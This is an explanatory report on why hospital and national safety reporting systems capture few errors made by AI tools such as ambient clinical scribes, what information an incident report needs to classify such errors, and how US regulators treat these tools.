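Some losses of detail are so subtle that they are hard to call errors. Yazdany compared typical treatment plans from before and after adopting a scribe. The older plan for a patient with lupus explained why reducing steroids came first, how to adjust another drug if it upset the patient's stomach, and when to send the patient to a dermatologist. The newer one listed only drugs, doses and one referral. Every line in it could be correct, and a coder who compared it with a recording of the visit might find nothing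 missing if the doctor had never said the reasons aloud. Yazdany no longer uses the scribe for treatment plans.

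## Why do reporting systems hold so few AI-involved events?

Pennsylvania requires hospitals to report patient safety events even when nobody was harmed, and its database receives more than 300,000 reports a year. It should therefore contain many AI-involved events, meaning patient safety events in which an AI tool played a part, whether or not it was the cause. But when the Patient Safety Authority, the state agency that runs the database, searched for them in 2025, it found very few reports that described AI as a cause or a contributing factor (*Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Patient Safety Events*, 2025).

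This was a preliminary search of a limited sample, and the article gives no counts. In most of the sampled reports, AI had prevented or detected a problem. In some, software caught a significant finding that a person had missed on a scan. Others involved software that monitors patients at risk of falling and predicts when one is about to get out of bed. It had often warned staff correctly, but they couldn't reach the patient in time. The few reports of problems attributed to AI included misread images and a new monitoring program that sent staff so many notifications that they were late to spot an urgent finding. The sample included AI used for note dictation, but none of the article's examples involves an invented or missing statement in a note.

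Analysts find these reports by looking for mentions of AI, which probably turns up more of its successes than its failures. When software spots a fracture that a radiologist missed, whoever writes the report will naturally mention the software, because that is how the hospital found out. A doctor who ordered a scan because an AI-generated summary listed an embolism the patient never had has no similar reason to mention the summary tool.

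A survey by ECRI (2026), a US nonprofit that investigates problems with medical technology, suggests that AI errors may be more common than the few reported events indicate. The 124 respondents were mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had seen an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, said that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision about care.

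The survey can't show how often AI makes mistakes, because one respondent may have been thinking of a single error and another of a weekly problem. Its most useful figure may be the 35% of respondents who couldn't say whether they had met a wrong output, since most of the people surveyed have jobs that require them to know what goes wrong in their organisations.

### Errors that doctors miss

People can't report errors they don't notice, and the first person who could notice an error in an AI draft is usually the doctor who checks it. In a talk that Healthcare Innovation covered in March 2026, Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health said that 75% of physicians miss an error in an AI-drafted reply to a patient.

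The figure seems to come from a simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. Twenty primary care doctors each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies, four of which contained serious errors. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, one misspelt a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

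The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* found that 20 doctors missed about two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. At least 13 doctors missed each of the four faulty drafts, and 15 (75%) missed the ketoacidosis. Only one doctor dealt with all four. Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts unchanged.

Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the good drafts contributed to the problem, because people's attention slips when a machine is usually right. The simulation may exaggerate the effect, since the doctors didn't know the patients and no one could be harmed. It may also understate it, since they had only 18 messages to get through.

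A trial with real patients suggests that whether doctors catch an AI error depends heavily on the type of error. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a children's emergency department that randomly assigned 153 patients to discharge documents built from standard templates or drafted by a language model. The analysis included 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts. Doctors removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added, but corrected only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly.

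Wrong expansions of abbreviations are easy to overlook because they are plausible medical terms. "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve) or morphine sulphate. The doctors edited 48 of the 58 AI drafts but missed most of the wrong expansions, so a hospital that judged their vigilance by how often they made changes would have been falsely reassured.

An omitted fact leaves nothing in the text for a doctor to check. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of omissions, but regard that figure as optimistic. In their reading of Biro's simulation, however, doctors caught omissions about as often as outright errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. Omissions may be no harder to catch than other errors for a doctor who is skimming, because skimming misses most errors of either kind.

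Doctors also vary widely in how much they edit AI-drafted notes. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a pilot study of an ambient scribe with editing data for 960 notes, doctors left 14.9% of the notes exactly as the software wrote them. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. An unedited note may have been correct, but differences this large are hard to explain by the software alone.

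Clinicians can miss errors even when their only task is to find them. *One note in three* cites a scribe company's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes and an automatic reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra flags may have been false alarms or errors that the clinicians considered too minor to count.

Once a doctor signs off on an AI error, it stays undetected until someone else finds it. A pharmacist may query a dose the same day. The Patient Safety Authority points out that a wrong recommendation the doctor followed in good faith may not be discovered until much later. By then, few people will remember which software was in use.

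### When nobody suspects the software

People who find an error may not trace it to the AI tool that made it. Nicoleta Economou, who directs AI evaluation and governance at Duke Health, said at the same event as Ratwani that patients and frontline staff may not know when AI is influencing care. Staff can use a device every day without knowing that it contains AI. Many hospitals also lack a consistent way to link a safety event to a particular AI system.

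Even people who know about the software may not blame it. A doctor speaking for the NHS described the false diabetes diagnosis in London as human error, and one patient told Healthwatch that staff had called an error in their record a typo. Staff could honestly enter either description on an incident form, but it would not help an analyst who was looking for AI.

An analyst looking for AI-involved events has to guess what words the reporter used. "The dictation put the wrong dose in" describes such an event, but a search for "artificial intelligence" won't find it. A search for the product's name would work only if the reporter knew it, and many AI scribes run inside a record system that staff call by another name.

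### Corrected drafts and other non-events

A doctor who fixes a wrong dose in an AI draft knows about the error and knows that AI software was involved, but may be the person least likely to report it. Checking drafts is part of the job, so correcting an error feels like doing the job properly. Rebecca Jones, who directs data science and research at the Patient Safety Authority, suspects that many clinicians see finding and fixing such errors as an expected part of working with AI.

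Patient Safety Beat's *Rebecca Jones on recent trends in patient safety data* also gives examples where it is unclear whether something counts as an event, such as when a clinician ignores a recommendation that doesn't suit the patient, or when a recommendation is less than ideal but not actually wrong. A dangerous dose in a draft is easier to classify. It could have harmed the patient if the doctor hadn't noticed it, so it is a near miss under the usual definition, though a doctor in the middle of a clinic is unlikely to think of it that way.

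Reporting every such case would also be impractical. The audit in *One note in three* found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes, or 24.8% without the invented identities and dates that a linked patient record might have prevented. At those rates, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would have five or six faulty notes to report. *For the record*, a review of ambient scribes in dentistry and wider health care, says that clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Few would then fill out a separate form describing what they had fixed.

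Staff apply a similar filter to events that hurt people. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, from the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), examined whether hospitals' own reporting and surveillance systems had recorded harm to Medicare patients. The patients were discharged in October 2018, years before language models wrote clinical notes. Of 266 harm events, the systems missed 49%, and the inspectors couldn't tell whether they had recorded another 16%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the main reasons. For 46% of the missed events, staff hadn't regarded the event as harm, and for 18%, the hospital didn't normally record events of that kind.

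Doctors also have a personal reason not to report AI errors, since reporting a false statement in a note they signed means admitting they failed to catch it. Ratwani says that electronic record suppliers' contracts typically leave legal liability with the hospital, and he sees the same pattern emerging for AI. A hospital might hesitate to document a fault if it expects to take all the blame.

### Lost in coding and on the way out of the hospital

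AI involvement can be missed even in an accurate report if the form has no field for AI. For example, if a nurse writes that the AI scribe added a dose nobody had mentioned, the scribe's role is recorded only in the free text, and a national analyst who counts codes will miss it.

Most reports never reach a national analyst. The US network of patient safety databases accepts data only from patient safety organizations (PSOs) that use AHRQ's Common Formats. HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025) found that three to 13 PSOs a year sent the network any data from 2010 to 2022. In 2023, only 23 of the 44 PSOs that reported working with hospitals collected reports in the Common Formats. AHRQ can't require PSOs to take part, and some hospitals are reluctant to participate because they aren't sure how well the law protects the information.

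Compulsory reporting is also incomplete. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* covers 94 harm events that hospitals had captured. Medicare or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside body, and they reported five. Both samples are small, and neither was about AI, but AI-involved events have to go through the same channels. MAUDE, the FDA's device database, is little help because most of its reports about AI concern scanners and sensors.

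### From 1,000 errors to five reports

As a rough calculation of how these losses combine, suppose ambient scribes make one error that matters in each of 1,000 draft notes. At the failure rate in *One note in three*, about 3,200 consultations would produce that many faulty notes. Suppose also that doctors catch a third of the errors, as they did in Biro's simulation. The caught and missed errors are then lost for different reasons.

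| Stage | Doctor corrects the draft | Doctor misses the error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in draft notes | 333 | 667 |
| Someone notices | 333 (all of them) | 67 (10%) |
| That person files a report | 7 (2%) | 7 (10%) |
| The report mentions AI | 3 (half) | 2 (a quarter) |

About five reports mention AI. If the form has no code for AI, all five appear in the coded data as ordinary medication or documentation events. Pennsylvania would receive them because it collects events that caused no harm, which is unusual among states, according to Patient Safety Beat. In a state that collected only serious events, the hospital would probably send none of the five to the state.

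Only some of these percentages rest on evidence. The one-third comes from a simulation with 20 doctors. The 10% who file a report is within WHO's range of 7–15% for adverse events. The inspector general's figures imply that hospitals definitely captured about 35% of harm events, but that includes events found through any kind of surveillance, not just incident reports. It also covers only events that caused harm, and most errors in notes do no obvious harm.

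The 2% is a guess based on the app comments that Dai and colleagues studied. Doctors sent 390 safety-related comments across 50,123 visits. If a third of the notes were faulty and doctors caught a third of those, they made about 5,600 corrections and commented on roughly 7% of them. An incident form takes more effort than a comment box, so the lower figure of 2% seems reasonable. The 10% for noticing in the second column and both shares for mentioning AI are only assumptions.

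With *c* as the share of errors that doctors catch, the whole calculation is:

reports = 1,000 × [*c* × 0.02 × 0.5 + (1 − *c*) × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.25]

A caught error has a 1% chance of producing a report that mentions AI, and a missed error has a 0.25% chance. If doctors caught 80% of errors, close to the share of unsupported additions they caught in the discharge trial, the number of reports would rise from 5 to 8.5, while the number of missed errors would fall from 667 to 200. Ranking hospitals by the number of AI reports they file could therefore make a safer hospital look more dangerous.

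By the same calculation, a new tick-box would raise the number of reports from five to at most 13, even if everyone who filed a report knew about the AI and ticked the box. It would not capture the 600 errors that nobody noticed or the more than 320 that doctors corrected without telling anyone.

### Could there simply be little harm?

Perhaps hospitals receive few reports because AI errors rarely hurt anyone. The discharge trial gives this some support. Reviewers found no seriously consequential discrepancy in any of the 117 final records, including those that still contained wrong abbreviations. With only 58 AI-drafted documents, though, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5%.

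*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* also supports this explanation. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one fabrication, which recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed it, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. The audit also found six omissions. When the same doctors wrote notes on those cases by hand, 21 of their 36 notes left out the same item as the AI draft, so doctors probably don't consider most of the missing details important.

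Checking works well in some settings. *For the record* cites a finding that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The doctors in Biro's simulation did far worse. A pharmacist, a nurse or the patient may still catch an error that the doctor misses.

Pennsylvania requires reports of harmless events too, and about 96% of the reports it receives involve no serious harm. If staff reported a wrong dose in an AI draft as they are supposed to report any other near miss, the database would contain many harmless AI errors. If AI errors rarely cause serious harm, that could explain why there are so few serious AI reports, but the shortage of minor ones must come from errors that people miss, attribute to something else or choose not to report.

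Reporting systems may hold few AI-involved events because AI causes little harm, or because reports of those events don't mention AI. A hospital that uses an AI scribe could test this by taking a random sample of wrong-dose and wrong-history reports that don't mention AI, then checking the software's logs to see who or what first wrote each wrong statement. If the scribe wrote a substantial share of them, the hospital's system already holds AI-involved events that aren't identified as such. If it wrote almost none, the case that AI causes little harm would be stronger, at least for errors that somebody noticed.

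Finding events that nobody noticed requires an audit that doesn't rely on reports. Reviewers could compare a random sample of signed, AI-written notes with the recordings of the visits, then follow the patients for a few months to see whether an uncorrected error changed anyone's treatment. The sample would have to be large. If 3,000 notes led to no serious harm, the true rate would probably be below one in 1,000, but a product that wrote a million notes a year could still seriously harm hundreds of people. A randomised rollout would also help if researchers counted the same outcomes in both groups, such as prescriptions that pharmacists query, whether or not anyone suspected AI.

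A jump in reports after a hospital adds an AI field to its reporting form would be much weaker evidence. It would show that staff had been keeping quiet or had nowhere to record AI involvement, but not how many patients had been harmed.

For now, the evidence for under-reporting is stronger than the evidence for little harm. Several independent studies show people missing errors or leaving events out of the record, while the studies that suggest little harm are small and focus on discharge documents. Multiplying the handful of known cases by 200 would not give a sound estimate of hidden harm, however, because most of the 1,000 errors in the calculation above might never affect anyone.

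### Flags, rewards and a lapsed federal program

Ratwani called MedStar's AI flag "a weak solution" and doesn't expect it to catch much. He still thinks a hospital needs some immediate way to report, but MedStar is also working towards regular testing of its AI tools. His model for this testing is the Leapfrog test, in which hospitals run simulated orders through their prescribing software to see whether it warns about dangerous ones. The testers already know the right answer, so this kind of testing doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error during a busy shift.

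Duke Health is also adding a flag, but with more support for reporting and review. It manages more than 100 algorithms, and its AI policy tells staff which reporting route to use. Problems that don't involve safety go to a separate inbox. Clinicians who understand AI help review the flagged safety events and work with the people responsible for the software to find the cause. This should help when a reporter only suspects that AI was involved, because the reviewers can investigate its role. They will miss events that no one flags unless they also look through the unflagged reports.

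Pennsylvania has chosen the easiest option to implement. Its Patient Safety Authority asks reporters to write "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the narrative, name the software or device, and describe the full context. This makes the reports searchable, and hospitals can do it today without changing a form. Like a flag, it works only if the reporter suspects that AI was involved.

ECRI offers a reporting route outside the hospital. It has collected reports of problems with medical devices and technology since 1972, and in August 2026 it expanded this free, confidential service to cover suspected AI errors, including those caught before they reached a patient. ECRI's clinicians and engineers investigate each report, tell the sender what they found, and can warn manufacturers, regulators and other hospitals. This could help a small clinic with no AI specialists a great deal, but for a large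 hospital it may be one more form to fill in. Hospitals already told the federal inspectors that they sometimes have to report the same event in different ways to several organisations.

Medicare now offers clinicians an incentive to track AI-involved events. Its Merit-based Incentive Payment System adjusts their payments partly according to improvement activities they choose from a list. One option for 2026, described in MDinteractive's *2026 MIPS IA_PSPA_34*, is to add a field for "AI-attributable events" to a patient safety reporting system and establish a process for finding their causes and preventing a repeat.

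The activity's use of "attributable" suggests that AI caused the event, which a reporter often can't know. With a field for AI involvement, the reporter would only have to say whether a tool played a part. The definition of AI is very broad and includes any electronic tool that supports clinical decisions. An old-fashioned dose calculator would qualify, but a practice might decide that a scribe doesn't because it only writes notes. The activity's description includes near misses, but the documents clinicians must produce are only "ideally" supposed to cover them. A practice could therefore earn the credit with a field that misses most scribe errors.

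Accreditors have encouraged reporting rather than requiring it. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health care organisations and technology companies, published non-binding guidance on the responsible use of AI. It recommends voluntary, blinded reporting of AI safety events, so that hospitals can learn from one another without identifying themselves. Removing names might ease the fear of blame, but doctors still can't report errors they don't notice.

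The federal government once planned a more ambitious effort, an AI safety program with PSOs that President Biden ordered the health department to set up in October 2023. According to AHRQ's *Meeting on the Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Safety Program* (2024), the program was to develop a common framework for identifying and recording clinical errors caused by AI, write the specifications for a central repository of incidents that harmed people, analyse the data and share advice on avoiding such harm. AHRQ invited PSOs and the public to an online meeting on 15 November 2024 to discuss how to carry out these tasks.

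President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. Two months later the health department announced that it would merge AHRQ into a new Office of Strategy. The government doesn't seem to have built the central repository. In August 2026, ECRI said that health care still had no central mechanism for tracking how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those outputs reach patients. Even if the repository had been built, it would have depended on the same PSOs that send so little to the existing national database.

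Reporters using England's national form are prompted for the maker and version of any software involved only if they tick the software box. HSSIB's investigation of ambient scribes is another way to learn about errors, because investigators can visit hospitals and ask about problems that nobody has reported. Wider safety policy has been slower to adapt. In July 2026 the National Academy of Medicine published a review of national patient safety strategies, including those of the UK and Australia. All the strategies predated the widespread use of generative AI, and none addressed its implications for patient safety.

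Australia's states and territories run their own incident reporting systems, so a fault in one AI scribe could leave isolated reports in several of them. The Australian team that classified problems with machine-learning devices used reports from the FDA's database in the United States.

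## What information must a report contain for an AI error to be classified?

An "AI involved" checkbox lets an analyst find a report, but the analyst needs more facts to classify the error. For example, the polymyalgia patient's note contained the incorrect instruction "Start prednisolone 50 mg daily." From the pharmacist's query, an analyst can code an improper dose that did no harm, but can't tell whether the ambient scribe misheard the dose or invented it.

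### One sentence, four versions

An ambient scribe works in stages, each using only the output of the one before it (Kuhn, 2026, *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*). A microphone records the sound, speech recognition software turns it into a transcript, and a language model turns the transcript into a draft, which the doctor edits and signs. Comparing the recording, transcript, draft and signed note shows which stage introduced the 50 mg.

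| Recording | Transcript | Draft | Signed note | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | The speech software misheard the dose |
| No dose | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | The speech software added a dose |
| No dose | No dose | 50 mg | 50 mg | The language model added a dose |
| 15 mg | 15 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | The language model changed the dose |
| 15 mg | 15 mg | 15 mg | 50 mg | The doctor changed the dose |
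| 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | 50 mg | The doctor said the wrong dose |

Without the recording, a misheard dose looks the same as one the doctor actually said. If only the signed note survives, all six cases look the same.

Some scribes also draw on the patient's record, so a dose in the note that is missing from both the recording and the transcript may have come from an old asthma prescription. The analyst needs to know which records the software gave the model before calling the dose a fabrication. Kuhn warns that a clinician's question can end up in the note as the patient's statement, so the transcript also has to show who was speaking.

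### Seven facts and what they decide

Two proposals for health care list what a good report should contain, and together they cover most of what an analyst needs. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) bases its list on reports of suspected drug reactions. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) lists a dozen items, which nobody has yet tested in practice.

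A report must include the **tool and model version** so that reviewers can tell whether a fault affects a whole product or only one release. Drug reports include a batch number for a similar reason. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis in which 44.9% of AI devices for radiology had received software updates, so a product's name alone could refer to several versions.

The **settings and instructions** help an analyst decide whether an error came from the model or from how the supplier used it. For example, an instruction to give a dose for every drug could cause a model to invent one. Neither proposal names instructions, although Balendran and colleagues' "software information" could include them.

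A report must contain the **input**, including any records the software retrieved, to show whether the model made the error itself or accurately copied someone else's. In the false diabetes diagnosis in London, nobody outside the company knows which document the tool received, so outsiders can't tell which of the two happened.

A report needs the AI's exact output because a reporter's paraphrase can hide the type of error. "The summary got the scan wrong" could refer to an invented finding or a missing "no". For a chatbot, the analyst needs the whole conversation.

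The **correct source** establishes that an error occurred. Doctors often treat giant cell arteritis, a disease related to polymyalgia, with about 50 mg of prednisolone, so the doctor needs to confirm the pharmacist's suspicion. Neither proposal has a separate item for this. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review of AI in gynaecology and other settings, comes closest by recommending regular checks of AI output against source records.

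A report must record **what the user changed or accepted**, because this shows whether the error went beyond the AI's output. In a study of 16 Kenyan clinics that Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe, reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient visits. Sixty-seven of those recommendations appeared in the final documentation. A report that recorded only the output would not distinguish them from the recommendations that clinicians left out.

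Reviewers need to know whether **other patients were affected** to tell an isolated error from a recurring fault. Sebin and Karaman Sebin ask for reports to include whether the error recurred and, where possible, how many times people used the tool. The number of uses matters because ten invented doses in 1,000 notes would be alarming, while ten in a million might be no worse than doctors' unaided error rate.

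### Why asking the model again may not reproduce the error

Doctors who suspect a drug reaction sometimes give the drug again to see whether the reaction returns. Balendran and colleagues propose a similar test for AI, in which investigators recreate the conditions of the error. With a language model, the test is much more informative when the error returns than when it doesn't.

If an AI scribe invents a dose in one of every 50 runs on the same consultation, 20 reruns would produce no invented dose about two thirds of the time (0.98<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.67). An investigator would need 149 reruns for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

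The reruns must also use the same recording, patient record, instructions, settings and model version. By the time anyone investigates, the supplier may have replaced the model, and the patient's record may now contain the signed note. If the tool reads that note, it may copy "50 mg" from it, and the investigator may think they have reproduced the original error.

Repeated runs are more useful for comparing possible causes. Balendran and colleagues suggest testing the parts of a system separately to find the one responsible. An investigator could run the saved transcript 100 times with the old asthma prescription and 100 times without it. If "50 mg" appeared often with the prescription and never without it, the prescription would be the likely source. The investigator can run this experiment only if someone has kept the transcript.

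### Deleted recordings and files held by vendors

Often nobody has a recording or transcript of the visit. Some AI scribes process sound as it arrives and never store a recording, according to Kuhn. Most US health care institutions delete transcripts once the doctor finalises the note, and many never receive the audio, according to a summary of *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

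Where files do survive, retention periods vary widely. UCLA Health keeps recordings and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores those from its Dragon Copilot scribe for up to 90 days, according to the Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?*. Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* lets a site set a limit as short as one day, after which deletion is permanent. Commure's *Data retention policy* specifies six years.

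UCLA's recording would probably still be available if a pharmacist queried the prednisolone on the day of the visit, but it would be gone if the patient took the tablets and fell ill three weeks later. Even if a recording still exists, the hospital may not be able to get it, because the vendor holds the audio, transcript, draft and data about the visit (Physicians Practice, 2026).

*Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that deleting the audio promptly protects privacy but prevents anyone from checking the transcript against it later. The paper proposes keeping the audio briefly, either until the clinician has validated the transcript or for a fixed period of quality checks, and then keeping only a transcript without the patient's name.

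The fixed period is better for finding errors. A doctor who fails to notice "fifty" in the transcript will validate it, and if validation triggers deletion, the audio that could reveal the mishearing is lost. A hospital could also set its AI flag to stop files from being deleted for any reported visit.

### General AI incident schemes

Outside health care, several organisations have designed reports for all kinds of AI failure. The best known is the framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the framework's 29 criteria, seven of which are mandatory. The table compares some of the 29 with England's national form.

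| Information | OECD framework | England's form |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in the event | Mandatory, with options such as "direct cause" and "contributing factor" | Asked about software in general, if the reporter ticks the software box |
| Product and version | Optional | Asked if the reporter ticks the software box |
| Exact output | No separate field, but reporters can upload material | Free text |
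| Steps to reproduce the error | Optional | Free text |
| Harm | Severity and type, both mandatory | Separate grades for physical and psychological harm |
| Drug and prescribing stage | Free text | Specific questions, if the reporter ticks "medications" |

The OECD framework's main advantage is that every reporter has to consider what the AI did. But its options are too crude for a hospital. One option, "overreliance and intentional misuse", would group a tired doctor who signed a wrong note with someone who deliberately abused the tool.

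The framework also treats an event as an "incident" only if it led to harm. The prednisolone near miss would be a "hazard", meaning an event that could plausibly have led to an incident. Other criteria cover human rights, usage licences and industry. These help governments compare sectors but wouldn't help classify a wrong dose.

In the AI Incident Database, run by the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, reviewers instead add the codes after a report is submitted. Perset and colleagues describe its two taxonomies. One has 70 criteria, mostly about the harm and its setting, and the other has 18 about the system's goals, its methods and the causes of its failure. The causes are closest to what a hospital analyst wants, but a reviewer can rarely establish them from a public account alone. Balendran and colleagues note that the database wasn't designed for health care.

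CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, recommends that AI incident reports include technical data as standard. It also proposes an independent agency to investigate facts that aren't apparent when someone files the report. This suits hospital work because the pharmacist can describe the wrong dose but can't obtain the scribe's instructions.

### The costs of a fuller report

Few nurses or pharmacists would complete a form that asked for all seven facts. At Duke Health, the reviewers of flagged events fill in the severity, the root cause and the steps taken to prevent a repeat (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026, *AI Safety in Health Systems*). This keeps the form short, but the reviewers have to start before the vendor deletes the files.

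Privacy is harder to protect. A recording contains everything the patient said, most of it irrelevant to the dose. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* raises the concern that it may also contain details about relatives and friends who never agreed to a recording. Balendran and colleagues suggest private databases with restricted access for sensitive reports. A hospital could also attach only the relevant half-minute of audio and the matching lines of the transcript. That would be enough to identify a misheard "fifteen", but it could leave out a remark ten minutes earlier about an old prescription.

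Hospitals have legal reasons to keep less data. Most malpractice lawsuits include a request for digital communications and metadata, according to *Always On*, a guide from the insurer ProAssurance. A transcript that differs from the signed note can create legal exposure, *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* warns, but an analyst needs to see that difference.

The legal status of these recordings is unsettled. In August 2026 a judge in Washington state ruled that a patient had no right under state law to a scribe's recording of her telehealth visit, because the recording served an "administrative purpose". Henry reports in *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says* that medical associations had compared such recordings to dictation and handwritten notes, and argued that all three should be protected from discovery, the process in which each side in a lawsuit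 obtains evidence from the other. The ruling concerned a patient's request for access, so it doesn't settle whether a malpractice court could order a clinic to hand over a recording.

The associations also argued that a recording contains no professional judgment. This helps with classifying errors, because the recording shows what people said before anyone interpreted it. But patients noticed several of the published errors, and a patient who can't hear the recording will find it harder to prove that the note is wrong.

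Sending a report to a PSO doesn't make the original recording or medical record a protected document. Joyce and colleagues want policymakers to consider further liability protections for sharing information about AI safety. Alaap Shah, a lawyer quoted in Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, recommends storing system logs apart from the medical record, in a repository that shows how the hospital managed the risk. This would keep the patient's notes readable and still let investigators consult the logs.

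Engineers at the vendor may know the most about a fault but also risk the most by describing it. Turri (2026), in *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice*, suggests a reporting channel that removes their names. But an analyst can't ask an anonymous reporter for a missing version number. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the reporter's anonymity and what happens after a report as two of seven choices that designers of any such system must make.

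Vendors may also regard their instructions to the model as trade secrets. A hospital could still count the errors under each version without seeing the instructions if the vendor numbered each combination of model, settings and instructions. If the AI invented more doses after the number changed, the hospital would have good grounds to demand an explanation. Joyce and colleagues recommend that hospitals require vendors to highlight version changes that may affect safety.

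### What software could fill in

Much of this information is already in a computer when the error happens. Pennsylvania asks reporters to type the AI tool's name into the narrative. If doctors could report a problem from inside the scribe, the software could attach the name automatically, along with the version, the time, the records it used, the draft, and every change the doctor made. It could also supply the number of notes written with that version, which no individual reporter would know.

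According to Joyce and colleagues, many health systems already keep an inventory of their AI tools that includes the model version. Turri proposes linking such registries to incident reports. An inventory can be out of date, however, so the version number should come from the software that wrote the note. The National Academy of Medicine wants automated, standardised safety measurement across health care, which would require vendors to record these facts in the same way.

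Balendran and colleagues point out that automatic logs can be hard to interpret and may lack the clinical context of an error. A log could show that the doctor signed the prednisolone note after eight seconds, but not that three patients were waiting or that the doctor had meant 15 mg.

The pharmacist is also working in a different program from the scribe. The automatic fields would appear on the pharmacist's form only if the hospital's systems linked the prescription to the note and the note to the scribe's files. Without those links, someone has to ask the doctor where the dose came from, preferably while the doctor still remembers the visit.

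## What do regulators require or propose to have reported after an AI tool is in use?

When an ambient scribe invents a dose, its vendor holds most of the files that could explain the error. Whether the vendor must report the error to a regulator depends first on whether the scribe is legally a medical device, and in the United States it often isn't. If it is, the duty depends mainly on how seriously the error harmed someone or could have. Regulators are now discussing other ways to find such errors, most of which rely on testing and sampling.

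### Which tools are devices in the United States?

The FDA has authority over software only if the software meets the definition of a device in federal law, which depends largely on what the maker intends it to do. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) lists the kinds of software that a 2016 law removed from the definition, including software for administering a health care facility, keeping electronic patient records, storing or displaying certain data, and encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease.

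Makers of ambient scribes usually present them as documentation tools, which brings them close to the exclusions for administration and patient records. That description is fair for software that transcribes what people said, but it fits less well when the software condenses a conversation and fills the gaps. A fact box on the FDA from the Norwegian Directorate of Health gives the example of a device that summarises a conversation and generates a diagnosis nobody discussed, which implies that some summarisers can be devices.

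General chatbots fall outside the FDA's device regulation for another reason. Their makers offer them for almost any purpose and tell users not to rely on them for medical advice, so their intended use isn't medical, even if many people use them that way. The man who swapped table salt for bromide was using one of these chatbots.

Software that supports clinicians' decisions has its own exclusion, with several conditions. The software must be for health care professionals, so a chatbot for patients can't qualify, and the professional must be able to independently review the basis for each recommendation. The FDA updated its guidance on this exclusion in January 2026. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that, under the guidance, the FDA considers whether software supports a professional's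 judgment or replaces and directs it.

The update also relaxed the rule for software that gives a single recommendation. The 2022 version treated such software as a device, while software that offered a list of options could be exempt. The FDA now says it doesn't intend to enforce device requirements when only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

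The condition about independent review is hard to apply to the false embolism. The maker might argue that the doctor could have reviewed the basis for the summary by searching the record. But nothing in the record supported the embolism, and the doctor would have had to read years of notes to establish that, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A maker might not need this exclusion anyway if it sold the summary tool as a feature of the electronic record.

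The FDA has not settled these cases. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which produce new text, images or other content. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA acknowledges in the paper that "some or all" of the current uses in health care may lie outside the focus of device regulation, but doesn't say which. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the paper mentions documentation software as something that may not be a device. Innolitics is a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

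### Has the FDA authorised a generative AI device?

What regulators require or propose depends on what counts as an AI tool. On 10 June 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA had authorised about 1,450 AI-enabled devices, apparently none of them generative. In March the FDA had given "breakthrough" status to a patient-facing generative product from the company RecovryAI, which speeds up its review but doesn't authorise it.

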